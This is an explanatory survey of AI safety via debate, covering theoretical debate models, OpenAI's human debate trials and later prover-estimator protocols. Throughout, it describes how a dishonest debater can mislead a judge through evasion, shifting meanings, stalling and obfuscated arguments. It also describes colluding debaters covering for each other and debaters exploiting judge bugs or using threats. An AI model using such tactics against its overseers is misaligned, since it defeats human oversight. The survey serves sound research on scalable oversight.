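Even with minimal moves, some collusion is undetectable. Suppose Bob has two minimal replies to Alice's opening, one leading to a win and the other to a loss. An honest Bob can't see Alice's private arguments and might choose either. If he has agreed to lose, he chooses the losing one, and no auditor can fault him. Maher suggests that an audit can detect collusion only if the standards leave one possible winner. Otherwise the remaining obstacle to collusion is computational, because planning a whole game that looks honest is harder, in the worst case, than playing one.

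I would not rely much on that obstacle in AI debate. Two copies of one model might guess each other's arguments without spying, and ten or twenty arguments are too few to make the planning hard. Zero-sum rewards seem a better safeguard, because the debater who is about to lose has a reason to object. Kovařík and Carey warn that without zero-sum rewards the debaters may start covering for each other, for instance if both are rewarded whenever both answers look good.

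### Debates in which every statement is true

Kovařík and Carey's own model, the "feature debate", consists entirely of true statements, so a debater can mislead the judge only by choosing what to reveal. It works as follows:

- A world is a list of features *w* = (*w*₁, *w*₂, …), each a number from 0 to 1. The debaters know the whole list. The judge knows only how probable each possible world was at the start.
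- The question asks for the value of some function *f*(*w*), also between 0 and 1.
- The debaters give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. The judge can check any one feature, so the model assumes that nobody lies about them.
- The judge's final belief is *f̂* = E[*f* | revealed features], the average value of *f* over the worlds that fit what the debaters revealed.
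- The first debater scores |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|, and the second scores the negative of this. The answer closer to the judge's belief wins.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten main bolts are sound, and the judge initially thinks each bolt is equally likely to be sound or faulty. In fact, all ten are sound. Alice answers 1 (safe) and Bob answers 0 (unsafe). On each turn, Alice reveals that one more bolt is sound, while Bob reveals something true about the paint.

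| Rounds | Judge's final belief that the bridge is safe | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | −0.98 |
| 8 | 25% | −0.5 |
| 9 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | +1 |

The correct answer wins with ten rounds but loses with eight, even though Bob's statements are all true and irrelevant. In another version, each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, and the claim is that they all equal exactly 1. One missing feature is then enough to make the judge certain of the wrong answer.

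Bob can also stall. He might reveal that the steel came from a supplier that once recalled a faulty batch, and Alice would have to spend a turn showing that this steel came from another batch. In a ten-round debate, she would then have time for only nine bolts. Kovařík and Carey show that a debater can raise a series of such problems, each of which may take several turns to explain away.

Short debates can mislead even when both sides stick to relevant evidence, because they can favour a side with a few strong arguments over a side with many weaker ones. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, six independent facts each double the odds in favour of a claim, and two others each divide them by four. Together, the eight facts make the odds 64 to 16, a probability of 80%. In a debate of two rounds, each side reveals its two strongest facts, and the odds are 4 to 16, a probability of 20%. After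 six rounds, the judge has heard all the facts and reaches 80%.

The judge in this model treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them, a serious mistake that Kovařík and Carey mention in a footnote. A judge who thought about Bob's motives would do much better. Bob could have won by revealing a single faulty bolt. Since he talked about paint instead, such a judge could infer that no bolt was faulty, provided Bob knew the state of every bolt.

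As in the game with the cat photograph, though, what the judge can infer from Bob's silence depends on how likely he was to object. Suppose Alice has shown three sound bolts, and Bob would have found and revealed a fault 90% of the time if there was one. The probability that all ten bolts are sound is then

(1/128) ÷ (1/128 + 127/128 × 0.1) ≈ 7%.

The judge strongly expected at the start that at least one of the seven unseen bolts was faulty, and Bob's silence isn't nearly enough to overcome that expectation.

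*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a judge with the same weakness. Debaters choose between two answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and then present evidence. Each mainly wants to be the one the judge picks, but also cares slightly about whether the judge is right. With two debaters and enough rounds, both give the true answer if it is slightly easier to support than the false one, even if they would rather the judge were wrong. If the true answer is slightly harder to support, both give the false one, even if they would rather the judge were right. Because they agree, there is no debate, and the judge has to accept their answer. Adding a third debater reverses both results, because the majority now wins regardless of small differences in the evidence, so the debaters' preference about whether the judge is right decides which answer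 they give.

A judge can also use the fact that debaters select their evidence. In an example from *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), a politician asks two economists for four historical precedents each on whether raising the minimum wage helps the economy. One economist has 32 precedents to choose from and the other has 8. Both can supply four, so the precedents themselves don't show who has more. But the first economist can choose four in 35,960 ways, and the second in only 70.

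The politician therefore announces in advance a random list of favoured selections, which will count for more. On average, the first economist can make about 162 of the favoured selections and the second only 0.3. If both submit a favoured selection, the politician chooses between them using a table of random winners, also fixed in advance, and the first economist can usually find a winning entry. Heckett and Conitzer prove that this method can pick the economist with more precedents at least 99.99% of the time.

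The method requires each economist to know which precedents the other has. Without that knowledge, the error falls much more slowly as one side's advantage grows. The method also measures only how many checkable arguments each side has, so it finds the truth only when the true side has more. The politician still has to check eight precedents without making a mistake.

### When the judge overlooks an attack

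In all these models, the judge has abilities that a person may lack. In the strategic argumentation games, everyone agrees on which arguments attack which, and nobody overlooks an attack. Arguments also keep a fixed meaning, as they do in the complexity proofs. Players can always tell whether a move succeeds, which they can't do when an error is hidden in a long argument.

The judge in a feature debate ignores how the debaters selected their facts, but otherwise starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying a judge with biased starting beliefs. In the bolt example, such a bias does no harm if Alice can reveal all ten bolts. If she runs out of time with one left, a judge who wrongly expects 90% of bolts to be faulty ends at 10% instead of 50%. Kovařík and Carey also worry that a debater might find something like a software bug in the judge,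 or use bribes and threats, which would work as long as the judge believed them.

Real debaters may have aims besides winning, and may make mistakes. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models debaters who care to some degree about the truth. How much they care, how often they make mistakes and how long the debate lasts each change the game substantially.

Of all these omissions, leaving out the judge's mistakes seems the most damaging. Suppose the clock in the bridge debate was correct, so the log is a fake, but the judge doesn't see why a file's date should matter. Bob's argument D then has no effect, and Alice wins with a fake log. A debater who plays to win has to plan around the attacks the judge will notice, whether or not those attacks succeed by the rules of logic. The hardness results don't protect against this, because a debater who has found one kind of objection that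 the judge regularly misses can exploit that weakness again in the next debate without searching through a billion combinations.

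## Trial debates at OpenAI: how dishonest debaters kept judges from the flaw

In the second half of 2019, a small team at OpenAI began running debates to find out how a dishonest debater might win. People played both the debaters and the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had recommended using people because they can debate any question an experimenter chooses, and the lessons should apply to machines. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe running debates, looking for a trick that let the dishonest debater avoid defeat, changing the rules to stop it, and then running more debates. Most of the tricks kept the debate from reaching its decisive point.

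### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into the same weight of water. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

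The researchers looked for puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single insight would settle. A question about slinkies was difficult to use because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why. Other questions looked promising until someone tried to argue the dishonest side and found it quite reasonable.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were meant to judge the transcripts, but they rushed. The team then brought in better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

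More careful reading might not have helped. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of someone who listens to two physicists argue but doesn't understand the problem at all. Each physicist says the other has made a mistake, and the listener can't tell which accusation to pursue.

### Evasion, and recursion on a single objection

In one free-text debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Exchanges like this let the dishonest debater steer the conversation away from the weak part of their argument. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides tended to repeat their most convincing points.

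The team's remedy was recursion, which makes one disputed claim the whole subject of the next round. Under the 2019 rules, a round went like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It has two to four supporting claims and, with the claim it supports, fits into 250 characters.
2. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
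4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

Both debaters write at the same time, and each has to build a case and attack the other's, so neither gains from speaking last or from only having to attack. Debaters can also concede a point, so an honest debater who makes a harmless mistake can accept the correction instead of letting the whole debate depend on it.

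The rules must also specify who picks the objection in step 4. A judge would be guessing, for the reason Barnes gave Filan. The 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose as a deliberately harsh test, so the honest debater had to be able to win any dispute they entered. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a later problem with choosing at random between the two debaters' preferences. Whenever the dishonest debater's preference was selected, they could return to the same question, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand.

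Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the deduction is 0.02. An honest debater who makes 30 choices to follow an error down to a single step loses 0.6 points and still finishes 0.4 ahead. A dishonest debater who makes 30 choices searching a sound argument finds no error, and loses both the 0.6 points and the debate. However, the deduction has to suit the depth of the argument. At 0.05 points per choice, the honest debater would lose 1.5 points over 30 choices, more than the win is worth.

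Payments also help only if the honest debater knows where the error is. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, meaning one with an error that neither side could locate, and they had no remedy for this.

### Misleading arguments made of true claims

A dishonest debater can also break a problem down incorrectly and then make only true claims about the parts. The team noticed that the honest debater did worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they built their own case.

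An invented example of this kind of argument uses the ice cube puzzle. The dishonest debater says that part of the air bubble takes up room below the waterline, and that the bubble is gone once the ice melts, so the water level must fall. Both claims about the bubble are true, so an honest debater who has to pick one of them for the next round will lose that round.

Barnes and Christiano's solution was to ask in every round which answer to the main question is better, given the answers in that round. The honest debater can choose this "meta-question" as the subject of the next round and explain that the meltwater fills exactly the space that the ice and the bubble took up together. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the overall structure of an argument, but the meta-question gives debaters a place to challenge every inference, a move known in formal argumentation as undercutting.

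### What "displacement" means

Recursion also made ambiguity a worse problem. When a debate narrows to one claim, the judge sees it without much of its context, and a few words of ordinary language can mean several things. A dishonest debater can then choose whichever meaning suits the claim under attack.

Barnes and colleagues describe one of their debates, about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

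Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kg, so it displaces 900 litres of water. At the start, 700 litres of ice and 200 litres of air lie below the waterline. After the air escapes and water fills the cavity, 900 litres of ice lie below the waterline.

| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | Does it increase? | If it did increase, would the water rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 700 litres | 900 litres | Yes | Not necessarily |
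| Ice and air together | 900 litres | 900 litres | No | Yes |

The argument as a whole fails under either meaning. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the ice alone. If the honest debater instead denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater claims to have meant everything below the waterline. A judge who sees only one of these disputes will find the dishonest debater's answer reasonable.

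The trick resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If a term has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent intends. But "displacement" might also mean the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, or include displaced air, and "weight" has more than one meaning too. Explaining all this in 250 characters is hard and didn't reliably work in practice. The judge also can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because the honest one will inevitably be ambiguous as well.

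### Questioning a copy that doesn't know what comes next

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. Barnes told Filan this was hopeless because nobody can foresee all the questions an opponent might ask. A conversation with Chelsea Voss led to another idea, which the team called cross-examination. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the time they wrote a statement, before they knew which part of it would be attacked.

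In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice.

- If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water.
- If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases.
- If it refuses to choose, the honest debater can rephrase the question and eventually show the judge that the opponent is being evasive.

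The copy might also answer at random, so the rules let a debater ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copy picks either meaning with equal probability, there is a 99.8% chance that ten answers will include both. This could hurt honest debaters too. If a copy of the honest debater gives the intended answer 95% of the time, independently each time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will be wrong, and the dishonest debater can show the judge that one.

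A dishonest debater could use this trick even when counting primes. Suppose it says there are five primes up to 10: three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first group is 2, 3 and 5, and the second has two members only if it also includes 5. When asked, the copy says "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10, which leaves only 7. If it had included 5 in both ranges, the honest debater could have objected that the two counts don't add up to the number of primes up to 10.

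In theory, cross-examination also extends the range of problems that debate can settle. When debaters split a computation in half, the state at the halfway point may be too long for the transcript. A dishonest debater can then describe it so vaguely that one reading fits the first half and another fits the second, but none fits both. The honest debater can't tell which half to challenge. Cross-examination lets them ask a copy of the opponent from the start of the debate for any bit of any state, which has the same effect as making the opponent commit to every state in advance. Barnes and colleagues report that this takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in exponential time. As in the original proof, the debaters need unlimited computing power.

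Nobody can copy a person, so the team had to approximate. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return the debate to the relevant round. The opponent then committed to a meaning, and they replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. Another version used teams of two. The answering debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the original statement, gave their own answer, and the questioner's team won if its second member could tell the two answers apart. The team had not tested this version when they published the rules. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a debater with less than a 50% chance of winning should always issue the challenge.

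AI debaters can have real copies, but a dishonest debater wants its copies to agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams, with every player identical, where teammates lose if they make different moves. Any method a player uses to predict a teammate also works for the opponents. They thought this game had no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

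### What the judge was told to assume

Barnes and colleagues gave judges more specific instructions than the 2018 proposal had:

- Decide who won the final round, and use earlier rounds only for context.
- Assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest.
- Treat a claim as true if both debaters agree on it.
- Look for evidence that a debater has lied or misled you, instead of weighing the overall strength of the two arguments.

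Deciding a debate on its final round makes sense only if the debaters chose the right objection at every earlier stage. If an honest debater picks the objection that leads to the flaw 90% of the time, they will do so in all five rounds of a debate only 59% of the time. In the other debates, the judge may correctly judge a claim that has nothing to do with the flaw. Barnes told Filan that a transcript shouldn't convince anyone by itself, because its force depends on both sides having played well everywhere else.

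The experimenters assigned one debater to be honest, so the trials couldn't show what happens when judges wrongly assume that one debater is honest. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy as long as judges who make this assumption usually favour an honest debater over any liar. But they worried about training, when both AI systems may be lying. A judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a system no reason to become slightly less dishonest. A reader replied that the worse liar would usually get caught first, so lying less would bring some reward. This depends on judges punishing every lie, including irrelevant ones.

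Treating agreed claims as true is also risky when the debaters are copies of one model, because they may share a false belief that neither will dispute. An honest debater has to be right as well as sincere, and the team ensured this by choosing puzzles that their debaters understood.

Looking for a lie is easier than weighing two arguments about unfamiliar physics, which is why the team preferred it. But it can mislead where the honest answer is uncertain. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply asks whose number was closer to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced winning and losing with a score based on how much probability each debater gave to the outcome. If the score is the natural logarithm of that probability, the dishonest debater's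 average lead is

0.98 × ln(0.9999 / 0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001 / 0.02) ≈ −0.09,

so exaggerating no longer pays.

Judges also needed to know what to conclude when a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection. The 2019 instructions told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted each conceded objection if the debaters had argued it. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" this was wrong. If an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning after conceding an objection and an 85% chance of defeating it by challenging it, they should concede, even though the judge would have accepted the objection only 15% of the time.

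All this depends on judges following their instructions. Barnes told Filan that the team had basically assumed they would. An AI debater might instead persuade the judge to ignore the rules, for instance by threatening terrible suffering if the judge picks the other side. The team asked judges which answer was better, because some claims, such as "the king of France is bald", are hard to call true or false. That wording makes such persuasion harder to rule out. Barnes noted that debaters could then argue about the consequences of the verdict itself, as some teams in American policy debate do when they tell judges that voting for them is a moral duty.

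### How much the trials can prove

In the interview, Barnes called "experiments" a slightly strong word for this work. The researchers tested most of the rules among themselves on a handful of favourite puzzles. In at least one debate, Barnes played both sides. Neither report includes a table of verdicts or states whether judges ever reached the 90% target. Even 18 correct verdicts in 20 debates would have been weak evidence of success, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 68% to 99%.

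The evidence for the failures is stronger than the evidence for the remedies. A few debates are enough to show that capable judges can spend an hour on a transcript and still go wrong. The researchers also knew the physics, so they could see which claims were false and how the dishonest debater had protected them. They mostly report impressions of the remedies. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they did not compare similar debates with and without it. They also did not measure how often judges found the decisive point, as opposed to picking the right winner.

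The team tried to arrange a harder test in August 2020. Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited people who were good at physics and deception to argue the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. By then the team was also screening judges, who had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The update that December described problems and remedies but gave no win rates.

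### Which devices survived

Theorists have kept both recursion and cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adopted cross-examination and added tools for inspecting the inner workings of earlier versions of the opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built cross-examination into their 2023 proofs and noted that one can question a copy of a language model by removing the earlier messages from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still recommends it as a way to make debaters commit to a position. Li and colleagues keep recursion, and so does *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), in which one debater assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims.

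Most experimenters instead used unstructured dialogue, which Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described as a deliberate departure from the earlier work. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* explains that a judge who considers the whole argument doesn't need the debate to have found a single crux, which should make the method less brittle. However, some questions become very hard or impossible to settle, so judges are allowed to leave a debate undecided, which OpenAI's judges couldn't do.

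Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let judges question the debaters in free text and decide when to stop. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used two turns of simultaneous speeches. Jiang and colleagues fixed their debates at five turns. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic agreed or disagreed with a proposed answer.

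Free text may have worked better in some of these experiments because the judge could rely on verified quotations. Michael and colleagues' debaters argued about a story that the judge had not read, and the software marked their quotations from it as genuine. A dishonest debater could choose misleading quotations but could not dispute their wording. The judges of the iceberg debate had no such text to rely on. None of these later experiments compared debates with and without recursion, the meta-question or cross-examination.

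## Obfuscated arguments: when neither debater can find the flaw

Recursion and cross-examination help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's error is. They do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020. In these cases, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has many steps and nearly all of them are sound. Neither debater can identify the flawed step that would decide the dispute, so neither can point the judge to it.

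Irving and others had noticed years earlier that the best strategy in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that the problem arises when people debate in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, it could arise with every physics puzzle they had been studying.

### The factors of RSA-2048

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

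Showing that a number is composite (not prime) is much easier than finding its factors. If *n* is a prime larger than 2, dividing 2^(*n* − 1) by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 15, 2^14 is 16,384 and the remainder is 4, so we know 15 isn't prime without having found its factors, 3 and 5. Similar tests work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

Suppose Bob is honest. He runs such a test on RSA-2048, finds that the number is composite, and proves that the test is reliable. Alice says the number is prime. Slightly tidied up, her argument is:

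1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has no prime factor from *X* up to its square root.
3. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so RSA-2048 is prime.

Bob knows that either statement 1 or statement 2 is false. But Alice has chosen *X* so that both seem equally likely to be false, and Bob can't tell which is without knowing where the smaller factor lies. If he could always tell, he could factor the number. He would point to the false half, Alice would split that range again, and after about 1,024 rounds only the factor would be left. The prime-counting debate worked the same way, except that Bob could find the false half by counting the primes himself.

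Bob can only reply that one of Alice's statements must be wrong, though he doesn't know which. Alice can say the same about his proof that the test is reliable. As the debate goes deeper, the judge keeps hearing one debater call a step correct and the other call it very probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could argue that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the failure to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the proof. In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike.

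### Twenty checks out of a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 20 in 1,000 chance, or 2%, of reaching the bad one. If the judge thought at first that the argument was as likely to be sound as not, 20 checks that find nothing wrong raise the probability that it is sound to only

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 50.5%.

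To have a 95% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps has an 18% chance of rejecting a sound argument after 20 checks. That is nine times the chance of reaching the error in the unsound one.

Bob's confidence in each step does little to help the judge find the flaw. If he knows that one of 1,000 steps is wrong, but not which one, he can honestly call each step 99.9% likely to be right, while Alice calls each one certain. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest physics argument, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

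Spot checks work on arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 steps were wrong, 20 checks would find at least one 88% of the time. The remedies researchers have proposed all use the difference between these arguments and those that a single wrong step can break.

### Why the judge can't just reject long arguments

Honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, can be long and need every step to hold, so a judge who distrusts all such arguments may reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out less than half of one honest argument and already had around 30 claims. In another, about icebergs, they expected the honest debater to lose if the debate went to one particular claim.

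Honest arguments get this long because experts often know things for reasons they can't easily give a layperson. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may see at once which approach to a new one will work. To convince the judge, the physicist has to replace that intuition with many small steps, and may be no better than anyone else at spotting a mistake among them. So the judge can't catch a dishonest debater by asking whether the argument matches how the debater reached the conclusion, because an honest debater's argument may not match either.

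One reader suggested Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument was suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work, because Bob's only reason for suspicion might be that, in his experience, this kind of approach gets messy. Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole case in advance, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Doubly-efficient debate has the same limitation.

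The original hope was that debate could settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class resembles NP, in which one party writes out a proof of manageable length and another checks it, except that in MA the checker can toss coins.

Their evidence shows that the problem can occur but doesn't show how common it is. When asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, Barnes said nobody had tested this systematically. Five years later, in comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes thought it plausible that a debater can't construct such arguments for every false claim. The honest debaters in the trials might also have done better by offering several independent lines of evidence.

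### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes Alice the "prover", who breaks claims down, and Bob the "estimator", who says how likely they are. In the current version, a debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
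2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol checks whether these probabilities fit the one Bob gave for the claim itself. Alice gains if they differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other.
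5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. At the end, the human judge rules on the last claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the ruling and whether she predicted the direction.

Alice's gains are Bob's losses, and the stakes grow from round to round.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims and needs all of them. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is equally likely to be the culprit, so he gives each one a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities fit together, so the consistency check gives Alice nothing. If she picks a subclaim at random, says that 90% is too low, and the judge rules on it, her average gain is

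0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.

Saying that 90% is too high gives the same average. Bob only has to be honest about his uncertainty here, whereas the earlier rules would have required him to name the false subclaim.

This works only if Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. If she secretly knew which subclaim was false, she could choose it, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. Irving acknowledged this in reply to a reader. The protocol assumes two similar models, and Bob may need access to Alice's reasoning.

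### The stability condition

Now suppose Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice gains little by pointing to any one subclaim. The protocol therefore limits how quickly small errors about subclaims can add up to a large error about the claim they support.

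An argument is "ρ-stable" if, at every step and for every ε,

each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε ⇒ the claim is wrong with probability at most ρε,

however the errors are correlated. A small ρ means that the argument can survive many mistakes. When all the supporting subclaims play the same role, ρ is their number divided by how many of them must fail together to overturn the claim:

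| What supports the claim | Failures that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all of them needed | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| A majority of 99 studies, of which 50 agree | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| A majority of 99 studies, of which 66 agree | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| Ten findings, any one of which is enough | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Alice gains more when she exposes Bob than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

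The main theorem has two parts. Suppose an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument. In a debate of *d* levels, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) on average, however much computing power Bob has. If Alice's answers are sometimes wrong, there is a strategy for Bob, using not much more computation than hers, that limits her average reward to about

(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(*d* + 1).

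Lying therefore reduces her reward. The second part doesn't require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, the protocol may reject that answer, but it doesn't reward her for false answers.

The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't show how to find it. The proof builds the strategy with a procedure that repeatedly uses the true answers, which nobody has. The computation Bob needs also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

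The first version of the theorem mistakenly defined stability by each subclaim's probability given the ones before it. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. The two probabilities can differ greatly. In the example with ten subclaims, Bob gives the last one a 90% chance overall, but no chance if the first nine are true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the original three authors on the corrected paper in July 2026.

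### Losing for a fragile argument

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. Prover-estimator debate assumes that Alice's argument is stable without checking it, while this protocol makes stability a rule. Bob picks subclaims at random, calculates ρ from Alice's own answers at every level, and compares it with an agreed limit. Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive.

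In an invented example, Alice says that a contract is valid, which requires a genuine signature and confirmation from at least two of three witnesses. She claims that the signature is genuine and that all three witnesses confirm it. Her conclusion would be false if the signature were forged or if her claims about at least two witnesses were false. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. The solution is 1 for the signature and ½ for each witness, 2.5 in all. He then picks the signature with probability 1/2.5, or 40%, and each witness with probability 20%.

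If the signature is forged, Bob has a 40% chance of picking it. If two of the claims about witnesses are false, he has a 40% chance of picking one of them. If he chose among the four subclaims with equal probability, he would have only a 25% chance of picking a forged signature. The total weight, 2.5, is the argument's "fractional block sensitivity", a measure from the theory of how many queries an algorithm must make. Li and colleagues use its equivalence to ρ in the stability condition.

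The weights show how decisive each subclaim could be. Bob can work them out without knowing which subclaims are true, because he needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on them. This is much less than the original proposal required, but someone still has to confirm that the subclaims settle the conclusion, which Li and colleagues assume people can do easily.

The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. A single honest strategy gives Bob a chance of at least 1/ρ^*d* of catching any false answer. Prover-estimator debate discourages lying only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy in it depends on Alice's.

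For a long chain of necessary steps, that chance is tiny. Suppose Alice arranges a 1,000-step proof as ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps. Then ρ is 10 and *d* is 3. If only one step is bad, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it, the same as if he picked a step at random. Other protocols that treat human judgement as a black box face a similar limit. To be right about this proof 95% of the time, Bob and the judge would have to ask at least 900 of the 1,000 questions about individual steps between them, even if they could see the whole structure of the argument.

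### Does this solve the original problem?

Barnes admired the technical work in the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate but thought its title "a bit misleading". The problem from 2020 was to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, but prover-estimator debate rejects both if both are fragile. Barnes pointed out that this excludes mathematical proofs and any other argument that depends on every step, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 report.

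Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute replied that the result should still change many people's minds, because it shows that obfuscation threatens only the acceptance of true claims, not the rejection of false ones. Barnes had always seen obfuscation as a problem about accepting true claims. They agree on the theorem but disagree about how much it matters, which depends on how many important truths are supported only by fragile arguments.

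Nobody knows how many claims have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that one exists whenever a claim has enough independent evidence behind it, but they left open how often debaters can find such evidence. The judge would also need to recognise that the evidence was independent, which newspaper stories based on the same press release are not. Barnes mentioned machine translation as a possible counterexample. A model that has learned a language without seeing any translations may be able to interpret a sentence correctly without being able to produce a compact argument for its interpretation.

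The corrected paper suggests that debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This would leave out long chains of informal reasoning, which a computer can't check and a single mistake can ruin.

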